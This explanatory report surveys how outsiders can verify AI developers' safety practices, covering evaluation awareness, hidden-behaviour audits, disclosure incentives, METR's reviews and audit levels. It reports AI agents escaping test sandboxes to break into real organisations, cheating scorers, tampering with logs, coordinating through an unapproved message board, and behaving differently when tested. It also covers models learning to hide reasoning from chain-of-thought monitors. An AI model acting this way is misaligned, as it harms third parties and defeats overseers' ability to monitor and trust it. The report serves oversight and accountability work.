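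White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly for the models with the stronger training against confessing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found similarly mixed results in medical models with planted biases. All three white-box methods helped an auditing agent find racial bias, but one of them, which alters the model's internal activity, made age bias harder to find.

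These experiments may not predict how well auditors would do with commercial models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers usually plant the behaviours through narrow fine-tuning, so the tools may work differently on behaviours that develop naturally. The investigators also had to find only what a model did, so the success rates in *AuditBench* don't measure how well they could work out which practice a developer used.

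### When a model recognises a test

A model may also refuse because it has noticed that someone is testing it, which is known as evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked the models which were which.

Each model's score is its AUROC, roughly the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.89. Among the other newest closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.83. The lowest score was 0.76. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company, so models released since then may be better still.

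A ranking of models may partly reflect the conversations and questions the testers used. The models all tended to judge conversations written by Claude as more like real use, and one fixed set of questions could understate a model's awareness by up to 0.08.

The scores measure models' ability to detect a test, not whether they use it. Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, and treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, also treats detecting a test and changing behaviour because of it as separate questions.

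Bengio and colleagues report in the 2026 edition that models increasingly behave differently on tasks they identify as tests. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of test awareness changed its safety-related behaviour.

A test can give distorted results if a model behaves differently when it detects one. Suppose a model refuses 95% of the harmful requests it classifies as tests and 70% of the others. It correctly classifies 80% of tests, but also misclassifies 20% of real requests as tests.

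refusals in tests = 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

refusals in real use = 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%

The tester would overstate the refusal rate by 15 percentage points. Asking more questions of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

### Safety scores and general ability

A model can also do better on a safety benchmark just because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. They combined each model's results on a dozen ability tests into a single score, using the statistical pattern that explained most of the differences between models. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by this score.

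The researchers regarded a correlation with ability below 40% as low. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which uses AI graders to judge how well models handle conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so these two supposed measures of alignment were about as closely related to ability as one ability test was to another.

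This isn't very surprising, because people generally prefer answers from more capable models. But a company could present such a score as progress on safety when it had only trained a bigger model, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". The two benchmarks measure helpfulness more than resistance to misuse, so their correlations don't apply to every safety test.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment among its original 21 models, meaning that more capable models tended to behave better. Among 19 newer models, the correlation was close to zero, at 0.07. The link may have weakened, but the samples are small. Allowing for the overlap between the original and expanded sets, the estimated change was 0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.78, so there may have been no change.

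The same study found large differences between models of similar ability. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.99 for safety, xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. Capability can't explain a gap that large, so the developers probably did something different. The scores don't show whether the difference was in the training data, the refusal training or the effort each company put into safety.

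### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that serious audits need more than prompts and answers. Their argument has several parts:

- A model can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so auditors may miss rare failures.
- Auditors can't study a product's parts separately, for example by testing the model without its filters.
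- The results depend on which questions the auditors choose, and a developer that knows the questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying problem.
- A model's explanation of its own answer often doesn't match how it reached that answer.

White-box access lets auditors search for attacks more efficiently, fine-tune the model and examine its internal activity. But even with the complete weights, they can't evaluate the training data or the developer's methods. They also need what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, to material such as documents, code, data and internal test results.

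*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, because such access provides concrete evidence about the system itself and works whatever the system's internal design. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. Evaluation awareness makes that guarantee doubtful, but the results at least come from the product rather than from a description of it.

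Black-box tests are enough for some questions. One successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, and a detailed, correct answer given without outside help shows that the model has the knowledge, so any data filtering failed to remove it. Watermarking is the main practice that black-box tests can identify directly. *AuditBench* shows that black-box tools can be better than white-box ones at finding hidden behaviour.

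That last result is weaker evidence against Casper and colleagues than it seems. Auditors with white-box access can still use every black-box tool, so more access never forces them to do worse, though it can distract them. In *AuditBench*, models altered to be more honest often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. When auditors had to tell whether a model was hiding an ability or lacked it, fine-tuning worked better than prompts.

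Black-box tests are much worse at showing that something never happens. If a model refuses 1,000 independent requests in a row, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

At that rate, a million similar requests would still produce about 3,000 harmful answers. The calculation also doesn't cover kinds of requests the tester didn't try, such as ones containing a secret trigger.

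### Practices that prompts can't reveal

For practices that leave no trace in a model's answers, outsiders need the developer's records.

| Practice | Why behaviour doesn't reveal it | Records that could |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | A model gives the same answers whether or not its weights are well protected | Access logs, results of attempted break-ins |
| Monitoring of internal use | The monitoring covers staff and internal agents, not customers | Alerts and records of how staff handled them |
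| Dangerous-capability tests before release | Running a test doesn't change the model | Dated results and release decisions |
| Following a safety framework | A release looks the same whether or not anyone checked it against the framework | Minutes, approvals and recorded objections |

Keeping the chain of thought out of the training reward can affect what the model writes, but outsiders can't confidently infer the practice from that writing. They would need the training code and reward settings to confirm it.

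If a model's weights are open, researchers can run the fine-tuning and no-filter tests themselves. They can also examine its internal activity, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did with six open-weight models. In all six, a simple classifier could use this activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. Researchers can therefore look for signs of test awareness without asking the model.

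If a developer releases versions of its model from before and after fine-tuning, researchers can also compare the two. Sheshadri and colleagues describe earlier work in which an AI agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning more accurately from differences in internal activity than from prompting. This comes closer to identifying a training practice than most behavioural tests do. But narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than the long and varied training of a commercial model.

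## What statements, silence and later revelations show

Outsiders seldom see the records that would settle whether a developer protects its model weights or monitors its own staff. They have to rely on what the developer has said, what it has left unsaid, and what is revealed later.

### Is silence bad news?

In theory, a company's silence about its security can be evidence that its security is poor. Suppose customers can't see how good a company's security is, but any company can prove it at no cost. The company with the best security will publish, because customers would otherwise assume it was average. That lowers the average among the companies still silent, so the next best publishes too, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain by publishing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument in 1981. If it held for AI developers, we could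 read a missing page about security as an admission.

The argument weakens once disclosure has a cost. Give each company a security score, spread evenly between 0 and 100, and let *c* be the cost of publishing in the same units. If every company below a threshold *t* stays silent, outsiders will rate a silent company at the average for that group, which is *t* ÷ 2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

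t − c = t ÷ 2, so t = 2c

| Cost of disclosure | Companies that stay silent | Average score of a silent company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the very worst | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 10 |
| 30 | 60% | 30 |
| 50 or more | All | 50 |

Silence is still a bad sign about a company's security when disclosure costs 10, but outsiders learn nothing from it when disclosure costs 50, because even the company with the best security stays silent.

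AI developers have several reasons to withhold details of their safety practices. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief, a plaintiff could quote it in court, and rivals could copy it. Anthropic (2025) redacted parts of a pilot risk report because they could increase the risk of misuse, or because they were commercially sensitive and of too little benefit to the public. METR and an internal review team saw the full text and could comment on the redactions. Wang and colleagues add that some companies may have no right to publish what they have shared with governments or other companies.

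The argument also assumes that outsiders can check a statement and will reward a good one. If nobody can check, a company with poor security can make the same claim as one with excellent security. The rewards also seem weak. Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the 2025 Transparency Index. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

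### Silence about model weights

By the end of 2024, five of the 16 companies in the White House study had published something that earned a point for weight security. In the 2025 Transparency Index, eight of 13 companies described their protections. The increase from 31% to 62% looks like rapid progress.

However, the change of sample could explain the whole difference. Only six companies appear in both studies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and OpenAI. Four of those six (67%) had already published something by the end of 2024, a slightly higher share than the later figure for the whole index. Nine of the 11 silent companies, including Adobe, Apple and Palantir, are not in the 2025 index.

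The criteria also differ. Wang and colleagues searched public documents for cybersecurity practices for model weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. They did not ask the companies to fill in a report. The Transparency Index has a single indicator on preventing theft, and its team did ask companies for reports. IBM had no points in Wang and colleagues' study but later satisfied the index's indicator, after writing its own report. It may have improved its security between the two studies, or it may only have answered a question nobody had asked it before.

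A developer can say a lot about its security without giving attackers a plan. For example, the security chapter of Anthropic's May 2025 report on its stricter protections covers the attackers it considered, access controls, monitoring and audits. Wang and colleagues think most companies could publish something more without harming their finances, reputation or security. Publishing the details may do harm, so silence about them is almost no evidence of what a company does. But an outline carries little risk, so a company that won't give one even when asked deserves some suspicion.

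### Vague claims and late documents

A company's statement may be too vague to test. By late summer 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous abilities in biology. Their case for safety then depended on the claims that safeguards prevented misuse of the product and that security prevented theft of the weights.

The developers gave very different amounts of evidence for their claims about safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI outlined their filters and published evidence of how well they resisted attack. Google DeepMind gave almost no information about its safeguards in its report and didn't say that it used filters to block harmful answers. xAI said it had deployed filters against biological and chemical weapons, but didn't describe them or say how well they worked.

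OpenAI said it had sufficiently reduced security risks, but did not name the kinds of attacker it could withstand. Anthropic named several, including organised criminals and corporate spies, but its standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. This may be a large exception, because an attacker who takes over such an employee's account could get the same access. Anthropic's statement is still more useful than OpenAI's, because readers can see what it leaves out.

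A detailed argument can also fail to establish its conclusion, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found of Anthropic's case on automated research. The Future of Life Institute goes further and calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Its evidence is that public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differ from how their companies do business and lobby. This difference is a good reason to distrust the messages, but it gives little evidence of what the companies' engineers do.

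Sometimes outsiders have no document to assess when a model is released. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an experimental model and published its model card only weeks later, and xAI released Grok 4 without one. Outsiders can identify a late card by comparing its date with the model's release date, but they can't tell from this whether the tests were late too. The company may have finished its tests before release and been slow to write them up, or it may have released the model while they were still running.

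### Filters that were off for eleven months

Published tests of a filter show how well it works when it is on, but not where the developer uses it. Anthropic stated that some users could access its models without the usual filters, and that it manually vetted these users for the legitimacy of their organisation, compliance with its policies and information security.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a much larger exception. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone with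 bad intentions.

A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so the missing filters produced no alerts. Anthropic later used one of its models to review every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

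This is reassuring about the harm, though the model may have missed some transcripts. It is less reassuring about how well Anthropic knows its own safeguards. The company concluded that it was now more likely to have other, similar problems it didn't know about. It also admitted that its February risk report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

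The earlier statement about vetted users may have been true of customers, and it didn't mention contractors. An outside tester with an ordinary account could have found working filters throughout those eleven months and correctly concluded that the public product had them.

### Rewards that depended on the chain of thought

In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI admitted that they had mistakenly let the chain of thought affect the training reward, which can teach a model to hide suspicious steps in its reasoning.

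In April 2026, Anthropic admitted in its *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had exposed the model's chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, summarises the history in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic had already found a separate, much smaller error in Opus 4.6. The chain of thought of a still older model, Opus 4, had also been exposed, apparently because the company hadn't decided whether it wanted to avoid this.

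In the same post, Redwood applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed. It had heard that OpenAI's staff were working hard on the problem, and noted that OpenAI's models readily described their intent to misbehave. In May, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake as Anthropic. Redwood's researchers know this subject well, but the models' openness had still misled them about OpenAI's training.

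Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI built a system to detect this automatically and ran it on past training runs. An AI grader that could see the chain of thought had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts at training tasks.

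Someone inside the company could have found the larger errors cheaply. Redwood Research suggests taking 100 random samples of exactly what the reward system received and reading them. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that at least one appears in the sample is:

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

A reader who checks 100 samples has about a 78% chance of finding at least one affected sample at OpenAI's rate of 1.5%, and at most a 1% chance for Anthropic's earlier error, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. These figures assume that the 100 samples are representative and that the reader knows what to look for, and no outsider could have done this check.

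OpenAI argued that the mistake had probably done little damage. The graders' scores were about the same whether or not they could see the chain of thought. A general measure of how well the model's reasoning reveals its behaviour was also about the same in both cases. Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern he would otherwise have had.

He also described a possibility that the evidence couldn't rule out. If the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalized only those, the model could learn to stop mentioning it while the general measure stayed the same. Since 1.5% of attempts were affected, this would involve 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives ten times that, apparently an arithmetic slip.) Even that small a share could matter in a very large training run, but the size of the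 run is a trade secret.

The strength of OpenAI's case depends on how readers treat the gaps in it. The reviewer found the case very reasonable if the missing information would support OpenAI, somewhat weaker if readers go only by the evidence shown, and not convincing at all if they assume OpenAI selected the evidence to persuade them. The same is probably true of most statements by developers.

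Anthropic's problem continued after April. According to a news article on the investment site Webull, the company reported in August that the exposure affected at least 2.7% of episodes for its later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that new controls were meant to bring it below 0.1%.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Developers test a model's hacking skills in simulated networks that are supposed to be sealed off from the internet. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from such a test and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases.

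Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and Anthropic believed this too. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had left internet access open.

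In the most serious case, a model extracted passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed, and neither had the two victims Anthropic was able to reach.

US Representative Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the three incidents. The timing supports this criticism, since the earliest incident dated from April and Anthropic began its review only after a competitor's disclosure.

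In September, Anthropic corrected its July account, reporting that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. These showed a fourth break-in, in January, by an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including logs from training and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as severe.

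Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models kept writing that the systems they attacked were simulated. It then reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the targets were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, and regrets basing strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude said it believed.

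The same problem affects one of the safeguards Anthropic has since added. Some of its new monitors look for dangerous behaviour by reading the chain of thought. When the company tested them on the incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

The threat of lawsuits and bad publicity may stop a developer from lying about its tests, but the developer can still be honestly mistaken about them. When a developer says that its tests are sealed, outsiders also need to know how it checked.

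### Tips, resignations and the press

People outside a company's safety teams sometimes notice problems those teams miss. In April 2026, Anthropic received an outside tip about its data-labelling contractors. The Next Web reports that the company confirmed a few of them had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, running without filters that block dangerous biology content. The route had been open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes.

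A tip like this is valuable because it is specific enough to check. Outsiders usually learn less from resignations. The American radio station WDBO reported in September 2026 that an Anthropic researcher was leaving because he thought the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. His departure shows that someone with inside knowledge was worried enough to quit, but his warning is too general to show which practices a company has or lacks.

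Many insiders may stay silent because of their contracts. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers cited a non-disparagement agreement that Meta enforced. OpenAI had such agreements with departing staff until journalists exposed them in May 2024, and it then released most former employees from them. A lack of complaints from a company's staff therefore means less if the company can punish people for complaining.

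Journalists also find things that companies have disclosed but few people have read. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long. The Next Web wrote that most coverage led with the report's rating of the risk from misaligned models, but considered the missing biology filters more serious.

### Why case counts can't rank developers

Most of these cases involve Anthropic. A reader who simply counted them would conclude that it has the worst safety practices in the industry, but a count of published cases depends on three quantities:

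published cases = actual cases × share found × share published

The following figures are invented.

| Developer | Actual cases | Share found | Share of those published | Published cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80% | 100% | 8 |
| B | 40 | 10% | 50% | 2 |

Developer B has four times as many failures as developer A but only a quarter as many public ones, and outsiders see only the public ones.

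The real cases suggest that the share found depends heavily on whether something prompts a company to look.

| Failure | Time before discovery | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's graders saw the chain of thought | Not public | A new automated scan of past training |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | Up to about three months | OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident |
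| An earlier Anthropic model broke into real systems | About seven months | Collecting transcripts for METR |
| Contractors used Anthropic models without permission | Several weeks | An outside tip |

Without these prompts, both companies would have looked safer to outsiders. Until May 2026, OpenAI's record on the chain of thought seemed better than Anthropic's because OpenAI had not yet run its scan. Outside testers can also reveal failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. A developer that doesn't give outsiders early access to its models also avoids this kind of report.

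The share published is even harder to estimate. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's August report moderately improved his opinion of the company, provided that it had not silently left out the worst. Anthropic did leave out at least one important incident. According to The Next Web, the company asked a Claude model with access to internal documents to review the draft, and the model objected that one of the incidents most informative about how Anthropic's models behave had been fully redacted. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not publish the incident.

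The Next Web adds that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals may have had fewer failures, searched less thoroughly, or kept their results to themselves. They can also see that Anthropic's candour drew hostile headlines and a letter from Congress. In the economic model above, such reactions make disclosure less attractive, so more companies stay silent and their silence becomes harder to interpret.

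Published cases can still show that a kind of failure happens, even at a developer with a large safety staff. They can also support a claim that nothing else went wrong, to some extent, if the developer describes its search. Anthropic's statement that it found no other break-in as severe carries some weight because the company disclosed that its search covered 481 million transcripts and used a two-stage scan. If a developer reports no incidents and describes no search, outsiders have almost no basis for judging whether any occurred.

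## Outside reviewers with inside access

A reviewer who can see a developer's records can check how thoroughly the developer searched for failures, instead of relying on its own description. Since 2025, a few outsiders have read developers' unpublished documents, questioned their staff and tried to defeat their internal safeguards. METR has done much of this work, including five published reviews of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that the risks from its models are low.

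### Testing a model and auditing a company

People use the word "evaluation" both for testing what a model can do, or what someone can make it do, and for auditing whether a company's staff follow the procedures it has described. A tester with an early, unfiltered version of a model can learn a lot about its abilities without learning who approved its release or who could copy its weights.

Tests of the public product couldn't have revealed that Anthropic's filters were off on its contractor platforms. An auditor could have found this from a list of every platform that ran the models, with the filter settings for each.

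Auditors can also check procedures by sampling. Suppose a company claims that its staff review every serious alert within a day, and an auditor picks 60 of those alerts at random. If staff missed the deadline on 5% of all serious alerts, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one that they missed.

This works only if the log is complete, and Anthropic's contractor platforms produced no alerts to sample. So an auditor also needs a separate list of the places where the model runs.

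Some reviewers have tested a company's internal safeguards by attacking them. In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In October it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The exercises also confirm that both companies had such monitoring.

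They don't show how much activity the monitoring covered. For Anthropic, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives a figure in its recommendations, where it advises the company to extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. If the monitored 10% was a random sample, a single bad session had a 90% chance of going unmonitored.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

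| Published | Subject | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, an internal review, written answers, one staff interview | Review before publication; no changes | Risk very low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto; one passage reworded | Risk very low but not negligible; some supporting claims weak |
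| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Unpublished supplement, written answers | Veto; no redactions | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August risk report | The internal version of the report only | Veto; no redactions | Risk low, but method questionable |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August risk report | Extensive internal data, staff interviews | Redaction; much of the key evidence removed | Risk low, but a warning threshold plausibly crossed |

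"Sabotage" here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in every review, so the most useful part of the reviews is what METR wrote about the evidence for it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the first review worked. METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that the training had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen them, to check for misrepresentation.

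Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR's question exposed a mistaken belief inside the company but didn't prevent the same kind of failure from happening again. About six months later, Anthropic admitted the larger errors in its later models.

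The interviews were a good idea, but METR managed only one, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. If one suitable employee in five would have known about a false answer and said so, one interview had a 20% chance of exposing it, and ten would have had about an 89% chance. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

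The May 2026 review shows what reviewers can find by asking for the data behind a summary. Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The company reported that none of them believed the model met its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first given answers suggesting it might. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model.

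METR learned through correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing answer. METR (2026) called the miscount a significant issue, and Anthropic was expected to correct it.

The survey had deeper problems. The lowest probability staff could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as a "no". Because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied a higher risk, it could correct answers that overstated the risk but not those that understated it. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, and these gave it no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

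A private correction can also make a reviewer trust the rest of a report less. Before the March review, Anthropic told METR that one set of experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to misbehave unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

Reviewers can also miss problems that the company has missed. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew then about the January break-in by an early version of the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found it only after August. METR's statement about public use was still accurate, but METR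 would probably have weighed the evidence differently had it known. In its first review, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers.

### More access, more redactions

The early reviews also assessed Anthropic's redactions. METR asked whether the company had marked each one and given sound reasons for it, whether the balance between secrecy and transparency was reasonable, and whether the missing text affected METR's disagreements. On balance, METR accepted all five redactions in the March 2026 report, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. It also noted that one redaction labelled as intellectual property covered text that was commercially sensitive but not intellectual property.

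METR staff spent from 12 August to 29 October assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In its own summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR warns that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than it should.

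Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster and so increase the risk that worries METR. This is a serious argument, but an outsider can't assess it without seeing the evidence.

The most important disagreement so far is in the companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where METR finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report. A reviewer checking whether a company followed its policy therefore has to establish which version applied at the time.

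The October review had much less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Such a review can show that an argument is weak or inconsistent, but not whether the practices described in the report exist.

### Six days at OpenAI

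OpenAI let three outsiders investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at the company for a total of six days, according to the copy of their report posted by beSpacific (2026).

The investigators learned things that no test of a released model could have shown. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on every task in their hacking test within four hours. They then worked for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

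This changed the explanation of the attack. The Decoder, summarising OpenAI's first account, had reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. The investigators concluded that the agents did so mainly to find out how the scorer worked. This matters for preventing a repeat because locking away the solutions won't stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

The report is also fairly strong evidence that one deployed practice, running the agents in separate environments, did not stop OpenAI's agents from working together. Someone who read only a description of the test set-up would have wrongly thought the agents were isolated from each other.

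The investigation left out a lot. It focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant, so it provides little evidence about what the agents did at other times. It examined the agents' behaviour more than whether OpenAI's staff had followed their procedures. METR had proposed that investigations of serious incidents should also examine how training produced an agent's motives, but that would be hard to establish in six days.

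OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators stated that they had noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions. Readers can therefore rely on the published findings more than on METR's later work at Anthropic, where much of the key evidence is missing. But OpenAI still decided who got access, for how long and on what terms, whereas air accident investigators don't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash.

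### Four levels of assurance

"Independent review" can mean anything from reading a report to spending months inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a scale for distinguishing such reviews. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, later founded AVERI, a non-profit that advocates independent safety audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

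The paper defines an audit as a rigorous check by a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims and assesses its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover internal use of models, information security and how the company makes safety decisions.

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from limited to very high assurance. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes higher levels as requiring more access and more comprehensive assessments. The claims in the last column are illustrative.

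| Level | What the audit involves | A claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems | This model had the stated filters when the auditors examined it |
| AAL-2 | More access and a broader assessment | Staff followed the release procedure for this model |
| AAL-3 | Still more access, across more of the company | The company follows its safety framework, including for internal models |
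| AAL-4 | Continuous checking, designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors | The company is not secretly running a model outside its safeguards |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The higher levels matter most for checking claims that something never happens. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a filter is on, but needs a complete view of the company's computers to confirm that no copy of the model runs without it.

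A published level would show readers how thoroughly the auditors checked, which the word "audited" does not. It would not show whether the company did well, because even a highly reliable audit could find that the company ignores its own rules.

### Have companies kept their promise to embed evaluators?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. The evaluators would watch models during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff.

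Anthropic has partly carried out its pledge. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

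Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. The team works separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see its work. Anthropic is wary of sharing the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when a question really requires it.

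Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
- The second tier gives more information and lets evaluators publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
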